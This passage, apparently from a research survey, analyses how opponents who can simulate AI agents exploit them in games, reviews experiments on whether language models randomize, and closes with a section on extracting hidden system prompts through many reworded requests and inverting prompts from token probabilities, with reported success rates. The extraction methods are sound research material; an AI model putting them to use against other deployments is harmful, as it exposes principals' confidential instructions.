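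This model assumes perfect prediction, which is impossible if the agent uses a random source that the other side can't predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes two kinds of simulation. In its example, Bob sends a robot to play a game against Alice, who can pay to analyse the robot first. Pure-strategy simulation gives her the exact action the robot will take, while mixed-strategy simulation gives her only the probabilities of its actions.

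Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1. Bob can send Uniform-bot, which picks one of the three actions at random as it plays. Mixed-strategy simulation shows Alice only that each action has probability 1/3, which doesn't help her, but pure-strategy simulation lets her win every time. Alternatively, Bob can secretly pick one of three simpler robots, Rock-bot, Paper-bot and Scissors-bot, each of which always plays the action in its name. Either kind of simulation then reveals the robot's action. The table gives Alice's expected payoff before deducting anything for the simulation.

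| What Bob sends | No simulation | Mixed-strategy simulation | Pure-strategy simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-bot | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rock-bot, Paper-bot or Scissors-bot, with equal probability | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform-bot with probability 0.3, Rock-bot with probability 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

If Alice can't simulate, she can't distinguish Uniform-bot from a secret choice among the three simpler robots, because she faces each action a third of the time either way. With mixed-strategy simulation, she gains nothing against Uniform-bot but beats each of the simpler robots every time. In the last row, Bob plays Rock 80 per cent of the time overall. Mixed-strategy simulation doesn't help Alice there, because Paper is a best response to both robots and she can play it without simulating.

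Alice can run either kind of simulation on any of these robots, depending on whether she can predict the robot's random source.

### What a prediction is worth

Let σ(b) be the probability that the agent takes action b, and let u(a, b) be the opponent's payoff from replying with a. Kovařík and colleagues define the value of learning the exact action as

Σ σ(b) · max u(a, b) − max Σ σ(b) · u(a, b),

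where the sums run over the agent's actions and each maximum is over the opponent's replies. The first term is what the opponent earns on average by replying to each action separately. The second is what it earns from the best single reply to all of them.

In matching pennies, predicting the agent's choice is worth 1 − |2p − 1| to an opponent when the agent shows heads with probability p. The prediction is worth nothing if the agent always shows heads, because the opponent can already beat it, and one unit if the agent shows each face half the time. Opponents therefore gain more from running a copy of the agent when its choice is harder to predict without one.

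If running a copy costs less than one unit a round, the opponent runs it every time in equilibrium and the agent loses every round. At a cost of 0.3, for example, the opponent nets 0.7 a round and the agent loses 1. If the cost is above one unit, the opponent never runs a copy, and the two play the ordinary game. Kovařík and colleagues showed in 2023 that simulation can benefit only the simulator in a zero-sum game.

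An agent with an unpredictable fair coin doesn't face this problem. An opponent who runs a copy of the agent learns that p is 1/2, which doesn't help the opponent, so it wouldn't pay anything for the copy.

In practice, a copy may be inaccurate, for instance because the opponent doesn't have the agent's latest memory. Kovařík and colleagues compare their model with games of espionage, in which a player pays for an unreliable signal about the other's action. If a copy is right 90 per cent of the time about a face the opponent couldn't otherwise predict, the opponent gains an average of 0.8 a round and would pay up to that amount to run the copy.

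### Where the secret is kept

Neither simulation paper covers private prompts or preferences, and the later one leaves games with incomplete information to future work. The effect of simulation on private information is therefore inferred from their definitions, and it depends on where the agent keeps the secret. The table assumes that, to an opponent without a copy, the agent is equally likely to play heads or tails in matching pennies. It leaves out the cost of running a copy.

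| Where the secret is | What a copy reveals | Opponent's gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the copy, and new each round | The agent's rule, but not the secret | 0 |
| Inside the copy, such as a stored prompt or a trained preference | The exact action | 1 |
| In a live random source | The probabilities | 0 |
| In a seed saved with the program | The exact action | 1 |

Suppose a principal sends its agent a private word just before each round, and the word determines which face the agent shows. An opponent with a copy of the agent can try every word on it and learn the whole rule, but still doesn't know which word the principal sent. The opponent is in the same position as Alice when she has mixed-strategy simulation. But if the principal keeps using the same word, the opponent can compare the copy's responses with the agent's past moves and eliminate the wrong words, as in the halving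 argument.

An opponent who can run a copy of the agent doesn't need to know the word if the copy contains it. The agent in the earlier example, which acted on whether ten secret bits contained an even number of 1s, was safe from an opponent who knew nine of them. An opponent who runs a copy containing all ten can predict the face without learning any of the bits. Encrypting the word doesn't help if the copy can decrypt it to act. A Harsanyi-style private taste that is part of the program doesn't help either, because the copy has the same taste as the agent, however widely tastes vary between agents.

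The agent regains its protection if it combines stored information with information from outside. If the copy contains nine bits and the principal sends the agent a fresh tenth bit before each round, the opponent can only guess whether the number of 1s among all ten bits is even.

If the agent uses a live random source, a device that produces new random bits when the agent acts, the copy makes its own draw, which matches a fair agent's draw only half the time. An opponent who can't read the probabilities from the code can still estimate them by running the copy repeatedly. If the agent shows Head 60 per cent of the time, a hundred runs will produce a majority of Heads with a probability of about 97 per cent. The opponent can then guess Head every round and gain an average of 0.2 per round. Kovařík and colleagues mention simulation by repeated sampling as a subject for later research.

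A pseudorandom generator gives no protection if the copy includes its seed and current position in the sequence, because the copy then produces the same numbers as the agent. A longer seed doesn't help, since the opponent isn't trying to guess it. But if the operator draws a new seed after the opponent has made the copy, the copy no longer predicts the agent. Any secret the agent receives after the opponent's last copy is missing from that copy, wherever the agent stores it.

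### When a coin is strictly better than a hidden reason

In Reny and Robson's model, players fear that the opponent may discover their mixed strategy. This resembles mixed-strategy simulation, except that the opponent learns the strategy by chance instead of by paying a fee.

If an opponent might be able to run a copy of the agent, the agent does better to toss a coin during the round than to act on private information. Suppose that an opponent in matching pennies learns, with probability λ, everything that was settled before the round began, including the agent's program, prompt and preferences, and otherwise tosses a fair coin. An agent that acts on private information settled before the round then has an expected payoff of −λ, while one that tosses a fair coin during the round has an expected payoff of zero. The coin is therefore strictly better unless λ is zero, in which case the two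 are equally good.

A hidden reason and a coin also do equally well if the opponent discovers the action itself. The agent then loses the round whichever it used, so its expected payoff is −λ in both cases. Robson used this kind of leak in a 1994 model. *Informationally Robust Equilibria*, a later working paper on the same idea, considers the case where one player may learn the other's action before choosing its own. A coin is strictly better than a hidden reason only if the opponent might learn the reason without also learning how the coin will land.

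The fear of discovery also affects how far an agent should exploit a weak opponent. Suppose λ is 0.1, the agent wins when the faces match, and an opponent who discovers nothing shows Head 55 per cent of the time. By always showing Head, the agent earns 0.1 on average if its strategy stays hidden and loses 1 if it doesn't, for an expected payoff of

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.01.

The agent does better to toss a fair coin and earn zero. But if the opponent shows Head 60 per cent of the time, always showing Head earns 0.08, so the agent should take the risk.

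Reny and Robson interpret a mixed strategy as a combination of deliberate randomization and the opponent's uncertainty about which randomization the player will use. The balance between the two depends on whether the player would be worse off if the opponent discovered that randomization. They find that players deliberately randomize whenever the actions used in an equilibrium contain a cycle of best replies. Matching pennies has such a cycle, because whichever player is losing always wants to turn their coin over.

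In a coordination game, a player benefits when the other player discovers their choice. Suppose two people each get 1 if they go to the same one of two cafés and 0 otherwise, and each expects the other to choose either café with probability 1/2. Someone who tosses a coin meets the other person half the time, even if the other discovers the coin's probabilities. If someone has already settled on one café and the other discovers this with probability λ, their expected payoff is (1 − λ)/2 + λ, which is 0.55 when λ is 0.1, so they have no reason to toss a coin.

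Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, repeats the complaint that classical decision theory never makes a coin toss the uniquely correct choice. However, the theory assumes that the agent's choice doesn't affect the state of the world. If an opponent may discover the agent's strategy, the opponent's move depends on that strategy, and tossing a coin can be the only best choice.

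Zollman also worries that people who strictly prefer a coin toss to one of the options would regret the toss as soon as they saw the coin land on that option. This regret doesn't arise in matching pennies when the opponent can discover only the probabilities. An agent that sees its coin land heads still has an expected payoff of zero, because the opponent hasn't seen the result.

Zollman says the coin could also be a confederate who chooses for the person. A principal who sends the agent a private message just before each round is such a confederate. Until the message arrives, neither the agent nor a copy of it can know what the agent will do.

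### Unpredictability can destroy trust

In games of pure conflict, an agent has reason to prevent simulation or make it useless, but it may do better if others can predict it when both sides could gain from trusting each other.

Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this with an investment. Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000 or walk out. If she lends the money, the robot can either cooperate, so that she and Bob split a $40,000 profit, or defect and keep the money. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

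| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob would send a robot that defects, so Alice walks out and both get nothing.

Suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot and learn its exact action. She can't simulate every time in equilibrium, because Bob would then always send a cooperative robot and she could save the fee by trusting it blindly. In the equilibrium that sustains trust, she simulates 80 per cent of the time and otherwise trusts blindly, while Bob sends a defecting robot 2 per cent of the time. Bob is indifferent because a cooperative robot always earns him $20,000, while a defecting one earns him $100,000 a fifth of the time, when Alice trusts blindly. Alice is indifferent because her expected loss from defecting robots when she trusts blindly is $100,000 × 0.02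 = $2,000, which equals the fee. On average she earns $17,600 and Bob earns $20,000, both much more than they would without simulation.

If the fee rises to $4,000, Alice still simulates 80 per cent of the time, but Bob now defects 4 per cent of the time. Her rate of simulation has to keep Bob indifferent, and the fee doesn't affect his payoffs. So making simulation cheaper needn't make people use it more, as Kovařík and colleagues noted in 2023. They also proved that pure-strategy simulation makes both players better off in a broad class of trust games with typical payoffs.

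Now give the robot a random source that Alice can't predict, so that she can learn only its probability x of cooperating. After simulating, she trusts the robot if

20x − 100(1 − x) ≥ 0,

which requires x to be at least 100/120, or about 83 per cent. Bob has no reason to send a robot that cooperates more often than this. A robot that always cooperates earns him 20 when Alice trusts it, whereas one that cooperates 83 per cent of the time earns about 33.

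But a robot that cooperates 83 per cent of the time leaves Alice with an expected payoff of zero before the fee. Simulating would cost her $2,000 and gain her nothing, so she doesn't do it. A cooperation rate of 85 per cent would cover her fee, but she has already paid it when she decides whether to trust the robot, so Bob can go below that rate without losing her trust. Once Alice stops simulating, Bob sends a robot that always defects, and she walks out. This is the only equilibrium. Bob's access to an unpredictable coin has cost him $20,000 and Alice $17,600.

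A private instruction outside the copy would be at least as damaging as a live random source. With a random source, Alice can still verify the robot's probability of cooperating. If the robot instead obeys a last-minute message from Bob, she can use a copy to learn how it responds to each message but not which message Bob will send, and he would tell it to defect.

Kovařík and colleagues generalized this negative result, showing that mixed-strategy simulation can't make both players better off in any game where the simulated player sees the other's action before choosing its own. Bob can treat Alice as badly as possible unless she takes the action he wants, and make that action only just good enough for her to choose it. Alice then gets no more than she could have guaranteed herself without simulating, so she won't give up any payoff to simulate him.

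### Partial trust, coordination and passwords

Trust is still possible with an unpredictable robot if Alice has a reasonable alternative to trusting it fully. Suppose she can also keep the money in a safer jurisdiction with higher taxes, which lowers the profits but limits what the robot can steal. The robot can't tell whether she has done this.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
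| **Alice trusts fully** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice trusts partly** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **Alice walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice prefers full trust to partial trust if

20x − 100(1 − x) ≥ 10x − 25(1 − x),

which requires x to be at least 75/85, or about 88.2 per cent. Below this threshold she would switch to partial trust, and Bob would earn at most about 14 instead of 29. He therefore stops at 88.2 per cent, which leaves Alice with an expected payoff of 5.9 from trusting the robot. Since this is more than zero, a simulation can be worth its fee.

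With a fee of $2,000, there is an equilibrium in which Bob sends the 88.2 per cent robot 92 per cent of the time and a robot that always defects 8 per cent of the time. Alice simulates about 31 per cent of the time and otherwise gives partial trust without simulating. When she simulates, she fully trusts the 88.2 per cent robot and walks out on the one that always defects. She earns about $3,400 on average and Bob about $17,200. Both do better than if she had walked out, but Alice earns much less than the $17,600 she would get with pure-strategy simulation in the simpler game.

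Mixed-strategy simulation can also help players coordinate. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, Alice and the robot must choose the same one of two projects before the question of trust arises, and either can opt out. Both would opt out if Alice had no way to simulate the robot, but simulation lets Bob usually send a robot to the project Alice prefers and sometimes to the one he prefers. Each robot cooperates just often enough for Alice to trust it, but she is still willing to pay for a simulation because she learns from it which project to choose.

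There is probably no simple test for whether simulation will help. Kovařík and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard in general to decide whether mixed-strategy simulation creates an equilibrium better for both players.

Sometimes cooperation requires the agent to keep a secret. Suppose that after cooperating with Alice, Bob must put his profits in a password-protected account. If Alice can predict everything Bob does, she can predict the password and steal the money. Expecting this, Bob refuses to deal with her. If she can learn only the probabilities of his actions, a randomly generated password is safe, and the two can cooperate. Kovařík and colleagues used this idea to build a game in which mixed-strategy simulation, but not pure-strategy simulation, makes both players better off.

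An agent might therefore want to be predictable in one decision and unpredictable in another. Bob's robot could follow a fixed rule when deciding whether to cooperate, so that anyone with a copy could check it, and use a live random source only for the password. If Bob sent the robot one secret message to settle both decisions, the password would be protected, but someone with a copy could no longer check whether the robot would cooperate.

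### Hidden and visible instructions

Economists studied a similar problem in delegation long before anyone could copy an agent. A principal commits itself to a course of action when it gives an agent instructions that the principal can't later change. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces this idea to Schelling and lists salespeople, lawyers and sports agents as examples of representatives that players use strategically. The commitment influences a rival only if the rival knows about it.

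A game from Kovařík and colleagues illustrates the value of visibility. A rival chooses Up or Down, and a principal's agent chooses Left or Right. Each payoff pair lists the rival's payoff first and the principal's second.

| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival plays Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Rival plays Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the principal gets one unit more if its agent plays Left. The rival therefore expects Left and plays Down, and the principal gets 1. If the principal could publicly and irrevocably instruct its agent to play Right, the rival would play Up and the principal would get 2. A hidden instruction doesn't have this effect, because if the rival played Up, the principal would secretly order Left and get 3. The rival knows this, so it plays Down whatever the principal claims to have ordered.

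Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether contracts that rivals can't see can serve as commitments. He found that delegating under such contracts produces the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as playing in person if everyone knows that two conditions hold. The principal and the agent must have the same preferences over income and effort, and some contract must solve the usual problems of motivating an agent and sharing risk with it.

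Katz expected the conditions to fail in most real cases. When they fail, a term that the principal includes only to motivate the agent or share risk may also commit the agent in its dealings with others. For example, rivals who know that firms in an industry have to pay their sales staff by commission can expect aggressive selling without seeing anyone's contract. Training could commit an AI agent in a similar way. A rival who knows that a model refuses certain orders can rely on the refusal without seeing the private prompt.

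Publishing the instructions may not be enough if the principal can change them in secret. *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) studies principals who announce contracts publicly but can always renegotiate them privately with their agents. Whether the announcement still works as a commitment depends on how the agents' actions interact and on how the rival's actions directly affect each principal. A company that publishes its agent's standard prompt but can add private instructions is in a similar position.

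Running a copy of the agent can replace a public contract if the copy contains the principal's instructions. Suppose the rival in the table can learn the agent's exact action by giving up 0.1 of its payoff. In one equilibrium, the rival runs a copy half the time and otherwise plays Up, while the principal orders Right 95 per cent of the time. The principal earns 2 on average, as much as with a public commitment, and the rival earns 0.95. In this equilibrium, the rival's ability to copy the agent helps the principal and hurts the rival. The original equilibrium, in which the agent plays Left and the rival plays Down, also survives. It is the only one that remains if the principal sends its instruction after the rival has made the copy.

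A principal can sometimes do better still by publishing the probabilities and hiding only the draw. If the rival can see that the agent will play Right with a probability just above 2/3 and Left otherwise, it still prefers Up, which earns it 2/3 on average, slightly more than Down. The principal then earns about 2.33, compared with 2 from a public commitment to Right. This requires a random source whose probabilities the rival can check but whose outcome it can't predict. A private instruction hides the probabilities too, so the rival has no reason to believe that the principal will order Right.

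## Whether private prompts and instructions vary a language model's choices as needed

An agent can be predictable even when its principal keeps the instructions secret, because many different instructions may lead to the same action. Whether a private prompt can replace explicit randomization therefore depends on how the language model's choices vary with the prompt.

### The prompt as a type

Let x be the principal's private prompt and z the public input, such as the rules of the game and the moves so far. A deterministic model is a fixed function f, and the agent's action is

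a = f(x, z).

The prompt is the agent's type because it contains everything the agent knows privately. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) defines a strategy more generally, as a map from an agent's information to probabilities over its actions. With a deterministic model, each probability is 0 or 1, so an opponent who knows the model and z can be uncertain only about x.

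If μ(x) is the probability that a principal writes prompt x, an opponent who knows only the model, μ and z expects Head with probability

P(Head | z) = Σ μ(x), summed over all prompts x for which f(x, z) = Head.

For purification to work, some prompts must lead to Head and others to Tail. For each public input, the total probability of the prompts that lead to Head must be close to the equilibrium probability of Head. The opponent must also learn nothing about x from its own prompt or any other principal's prompt.

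In the matcher–evader game, about 250 out of 1,000 principals would have to write prompts that lead to Head. The prompts needn't name either action, since a request to be cautious might happen to produce Tail. But principals have no reason to write prompts in the right proportions. Harsanyi's players reach those proportions by adjusting their cut-offs to what they expect the opponent to do. A model does the same only if it works out the right cut-off from the public input.

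### What "deterministic" means for a served model

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) describes a model's output as a function of its prompt, its temperature and a random seed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so the seed has no effect.

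Even so, a model on a company's servers can give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of requests the server handles together. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

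This accidental variation is a poor defence. If it makes an agent show the other face in 3 per cent of rounds, an opponent who always expects the usual face still gains an average of 0.94 units a round. Nobody chose the 3 per cent rate, and the company could change it without notice by updating its software.

Raising the temperature introduces real randomness, but the resulting probabilities aren't necessarily useful. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), Llama-3 answered heads in all 660 coin flips at temperatures from 0 to 1. Training a model to be an assistant may be partly responsible for such biases. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) compared a Llama 3.1 base model, trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to be helpful assistants. When the models wrote sequences of ten integers, only the base model repeated numbers about as often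 as a real random generator.

### The order of the options as an accidental type

No published experiment appears to have tested purification by private prompts directly. Such a test would collect prompts from many principals, run one model on all of them in a game with a mixed equilibrium, and measure how often an informed opponent correctly predicts the model's choice. Kang extends the convergence proof for language-model agents to agents that see only their own noisy payoffs, but keeps the condition that rules out matching pennies.

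In the closest experiment, reported in *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six models a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. The row player wants to match and the column player wants to differ. The table lists the prizes, with the row player's first, as multiples of a base amount of $10, $100 or $1,000.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

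Foster set k to 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top half the time for every k, and the column player chooses Left with probability 1/k. Foster tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each prompt had twelve versions, which differed only in the letters naming the actions and the order in which they appeared. Foster sent each version to the first three models 40 times and to the other three 10 times, always in a new conversation.

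When k is 2, neither action has an advantage. Asked to reason before answering as the row player, Gemma chose the action listed first in all 1,440 replies, Nemotron in 1,438 and Qwen in 1,432. The other three models each did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. Each action came first in half the prompts, so the pooled choices were close to even, but almost no single prompt produced a mix of both actions.

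Foster's pooled results are an accidental case of purification. The order of the options doesn't affect payoffs, but it determines the model's action, so an opponent who doesn't know the order faces roughly even odds. An opponent who knows it can predict the action at least 96 per cent of the time. Foster varied the order deliberately, whereas a company might use one template for all its agents. The order of the opponent's options also changed with the model's, so an opponent with the matching version of the prompt could infer which action the model had seen first.

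A larger prize can override the effect of the order. The next table shows Gemma's choices as the row player when it answered without reasoning and the base prize was $100. Each of the two middle columns covers 240 replies.

| k | Chose Top when listed first | Chose Top when listed second | All replies | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
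| 8 | 100% | 85% | 92% | 50% |

When k is 2 or 4, the order of the options acts as a perfect secret bit. When k is 8, Gemma usually chooses Top wherever it appears, so an opponent can usually predict its choice without knowing the order. With reasoning, all six models chose Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies when k was 8, much like the people in an earlier experiment with the same payoff ratios. A column player who expects this can earn at least 1.95 base prizes on average by always choosing Right, compared with 1.5 in equilibrium.

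Other irrelevant details also changed the models' choices. When answering immediately, Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labelled Z than when it was labelled W. As the column player with k at 8, Gemma chose Left in 21 per cent of immediate answers with a base prize of $10, 40 per cent with $100 and 25 per cent with $1,000. A principal couldn't easily predict or adjust the frequencies that such details produce.

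### Private goals, instructions and personas

Purification by preferences requires an agent to respond to its own payoffs, and Foster's models did so strongly. But they mostly followed the larger prize, whereas Harsanyi's players also consider what the opponent is likely to do. Suppose that 70 per cent of principals privately have a larger prize for matching on Top and the rest for matching on Bottom. If every agent follows its larger prize, the column player sees Top 70 per cent of the time and always chooses Right. In equilibrium, two-sevenths of the agents with a larger prize on Top would choose Bottom anyway, so Top would be played half the time. Foster told both players all the prizes, so the experiment doesn't show what models would do if their prizes were private.

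The models' written reasoning suggests they would struggle to split up in this way. Foster read 68 replies. In 48 of them, from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku, the model calculated the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. Models that chose Right as the column player often cited that action's higher equilibrium probability. If every agent reasons like this, they all choose the same action.

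Direct instructions are more reliable. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, calling each model 100 times at each probability. When asked for "1" 49 per cent of the time, the models answered "0" almost every time. The models' built-in preferences affected their answers only when the two probabilities were equal. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, strongly favoured "sun" over "moon" at 50 per cent, but never answered "sun" when the prompt asked for it 49 per cent of the time.

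A model that always shows Head when asked for Head with a probability above 50 per cent, and Tail when asked for less, can't randomize, but it is following a cut-off rule, much like a player in Harsanyi's model. If a quarter of principals privately asked for a probability above 50 per cent and the rest asked for less, their agents would show Head a quarter of the time. The principals could get the same result by ordering Head or Tail directly. Either way, the model would respond as needed, and the difficulty would be getting the right share of principals to give each instruction.

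The effects of indirect instructions are harder to control. Yang and Zhang also gave five models a matching game in which the player wins or loses $1.50 after choosing heads and $1 after choosing tails, so the equilibrium probability of heads is 40 per cent. As the payoffs changed, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 switched abruptly between heads and tails, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 followed more complicated patterns that were also wrong. Yang and Zhang then presented a nearly identical game as a story about a start-up that chooses between a luxury and an affordable product while a larger rival tries to match it. The models reasoned step by step about how to outguess the rival, and their choices became erratic.

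Personas, which are descriptions of the character a model should adopt, can change a model's choices a great deal without making a group of agents any less predictable. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), ChatGPT-4, Bard and Claude played trust games as selfish, unselfish or unspecified characters. Changing the persona had 2 to 2.5 times as much effect on the amounts sent and returned as changing the model. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) found that different personas led to different actions even when the payoffs stayed the same. But with personas in the prompt, over 99 per cent of the equilibria reached were the same environmentally friendly outcome.

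The same change to a prompt can affect some models much more than others. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added explicit payoffs to stories based on the prisoners' dilemma and Chicken, a game in which each player hopes the other will back down. Equilibrium choices became 7.7 percentage points more common on average across 14 models, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found that three large models always cooperated in the prisoners' dilemma when they answered directly, but not when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". The prisoners' dilemma doesn't require players to be unpredictable, and Chicken has pure equilibria as well as a mixed one, so these results show only that prompts can change choices.

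*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) gave models private values in a game with a mixed equilibrium. Each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. A player who challenges a claim gains 4 if it was a bluff and loses 2 if it was honest. In the equilibrium the study computed, a third of the claims at each level that can be challenged are bluffs, so challenging breaks even on average. The models played differently from one another, so a prompt that produced the right share of bluffs with one model might not do so with another.

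### A private string as a secret signal

Instead of relying on goals, a principal could add an irrelevant string of characters to the prompt and tell the agent how to turn the string into a choice. A simple rule is to add the characters' numerical codes and show Head if the sum is even. The string is a private signal if the opponent can't see it.

Using many characters helps even if each one is far from random, as with the earlier rule that combined several secret bits. If the codes are independent and each is even with probability 0.9, the sum of twenty codes is even with probability 0.506. Misaki and Akiba prove a bound of this kind for choices among more than two options.

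In their own method, the model itself writes a random string before choosing. In the main test, five models each made ten sets of 100 choices for every target distribution. When GPT-4o was asked for heads 30 per cent of the time without a string, it scored the same as it would have by always answering tails. With a string, its error fell by 92 per cent, measured as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between actual and requested frequencies. DeepSeek-R1 with a string came about as close to the target as a pseudorandom generator did.

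Writing a string doesn't protect a deterministic agent from an opponent who runs a copy of it, because the copy writes the same string. The method works in these tests because the model samples its tokens at random, which is explicit randomization. Misaki and Akiba found that strings written at temperature zero look more complex after longer reasoning, but an opponent with a copy can still reproduce them.

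Another of Misaki and Akiba's tests is closer to a secret signal, because the string came from outside the model. Supplying a new string with each query made DeepSeek-R1's choices more accurate, although strings the model wrote itself still worked better for uneven targets. They also tried 50 paraphrases of the same prompt, with the options in random order. This worked well when every option should be equally likely, but less well for uneven targets. Differences in principals' wording might therefore produce even odds more easily than uneven ones, though the shuffled options and random sampling also contributed to these results.

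Foster's experiments included a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, which the model read as text in its context, much like a number in a private prompt. In a task with no opponent, Foster stated the probability of each action and let the model decide how to use the number. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma chose the less likely action in 663 of 3,840 decisions, compared with an average of 666 under perfect sampling. Without the tool, it never chose the less likely action.

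In the matching game, however, Gemma used the tool in only 7 per cent of decisions when k was 4 or 8, and its choices stayed far from equilibrium. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, found a similar reluctance to use random suggestions placed in the prompt. Two players each race seven horses of different speeds, one per round, and choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium. Before each round, the system privately suggested a randomly chosen horse to each model, which could use or ignore the suggestion. Over ten tournaments between each pair of five models, the weaker models mostly ignored the suggestions. The stronger ones tended to follow them when the prompt stated that random play was the equilibrium, but stopped doing so to exploit weaker opponents.

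A model given a private string therefore also needs a clear rule for using it. When the right probabilities are known, Foster recommends stating them and supplying a random source instead of leaving the model to decide whether to randomize. A principal who uses a private string could do this with an instruction such as "show Head if the number is below 0.25".

Misaki and Akiba tested their method in rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. Each match lasted 100 games, and only the programs could see the earlier moves. The model's average score was near zero when it wrote a new string for each game, while a model free to choose its own way lost consistently. The programs did not have the strings or a copy of the model, so the test measured only how hard the model was to predict from past moves.

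### Shared default prompts

Many principals may never write their own instructions. Suppose that 80 per cent of them leave the same default prompt in place and that it leads the agent to show heads. The remaining 20 per cent write their own prompts, half of which lead to heads and half to tails. An agent then shows heads with probability

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

An opponent who always guesses heads is right 90 per cent of the time and gains an average of 0.8 units a round. The opponent doesn't have to learn any of the secrets in the customized prompts, even if there are thousands of different ones.

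If the opponent can also tell which principals kept the default, it always predicts their agents' choices correctly and predicts the rest correctly half the time, so it is still right 90 per cent of the time overall. But it could then play only against agents with the default and win every round.

Principals who customize their prompts can restore an even split between heads and tails only if there are enough of them. *Computing Equilibria in Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (2026) analyses an equivalent problem, in which one player in matching pennies is sometimes unable to show tails. If tails is available with probability λ, the player must show it with probability 0.5/λ when it is available, which is impossible if λ is below one half. If 40 per cent of principals use a default that gives heads, five-sixths of the others need prompts that give tails. If 80 per cent use the default, an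 opponent who guesses heads will be right 80 per cent of the time even if all the others give tails.

An agent's default choice might be heads under one description of the game and tails under another. The agents' combined record could then look balanced even though an opponent could predict 90 per cent of the choices in each game. Foster's pooled results have the same problem.

Shared defaults also violate the independence condition if the opponent uses the same product. Whatever an opponent learns from one agent applies to every other agent with the same default. Foster raises the same concern about agents built on one model, which may share weaknesses even if their principals have nothing else in common.

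In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that copies of the same model behaved alike even though each made its own private plan before acting and the sampling temperature was above zero. They ran 20 trials of a game in which five diners split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. In groups of five GPT-5.2 agents, all five settled on the expensive meal, while groups of Llama-4-Maverick agents ordered the cheap one almost every round.

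## Whether prompts and preferences can be kept secret

Even if principals' prompts vary enough to make their agents unpredictable, a prompt protects an agent only while opponents don't know it. An opponent may get the agent to disclose its prompt, or infer the principal's preference from what the agent says in a negotiation. Some prompts were never secret, because the developer published them.

### The first measurements

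A language-model service usually places a hidden text, the system prompt, before whatever the user types. The model reads both, so a user can try to make it repeat the hidden part. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) tested how often this works in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*. They gave 11 models prompts known to the researchers, sent each model up to 105 differently worded requests per prompt, and picked the reply most likely to be genuine. The models had not been told to keep their prompts secret. A prompt counted as recovered if the reply contained at least 90 per cent of its tokens in the right order. The average success rate was 68 per cent for the most resistant model, Alpaca-7B, 86 per cent for GPT-4 and 95 per cent for Llama-2-chat-70B.

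A model may produce a plausible fake instead of its real prompt, but fakes tend to change from one request to the next, so agreement between replies suggests that the prompt is genuine. Zhang and colleagues used this agreement to judge which of their guesses were right, with a precision above 90 per cent for most models. An opponent in a game could likewise act on a recovered prompt when the replies agree and toss a coin when they don't.

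A prompt can also leak without the model repeating any of it. Before a model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities depend on all the preceding text, including the prompt. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from these probabilities. For Llama-2 7B, it recovered 27 per cent of prompts exactly and scored 78 out of 100 on a measure of how many tokens it got right. These prompts were short, at most 64 tokens.

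Many services don't reveal the probabilities, but Morris and colleagues showed that an outsider can sometimes work them out by sending many queries. A version of their method given only a single written reply never recovered a prompt exactly, though it scored 65 for individual tokens. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025) later combined the probabilities from several successive tokens and also reported strong results on hidden system messages.

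### Extraction from deployed services

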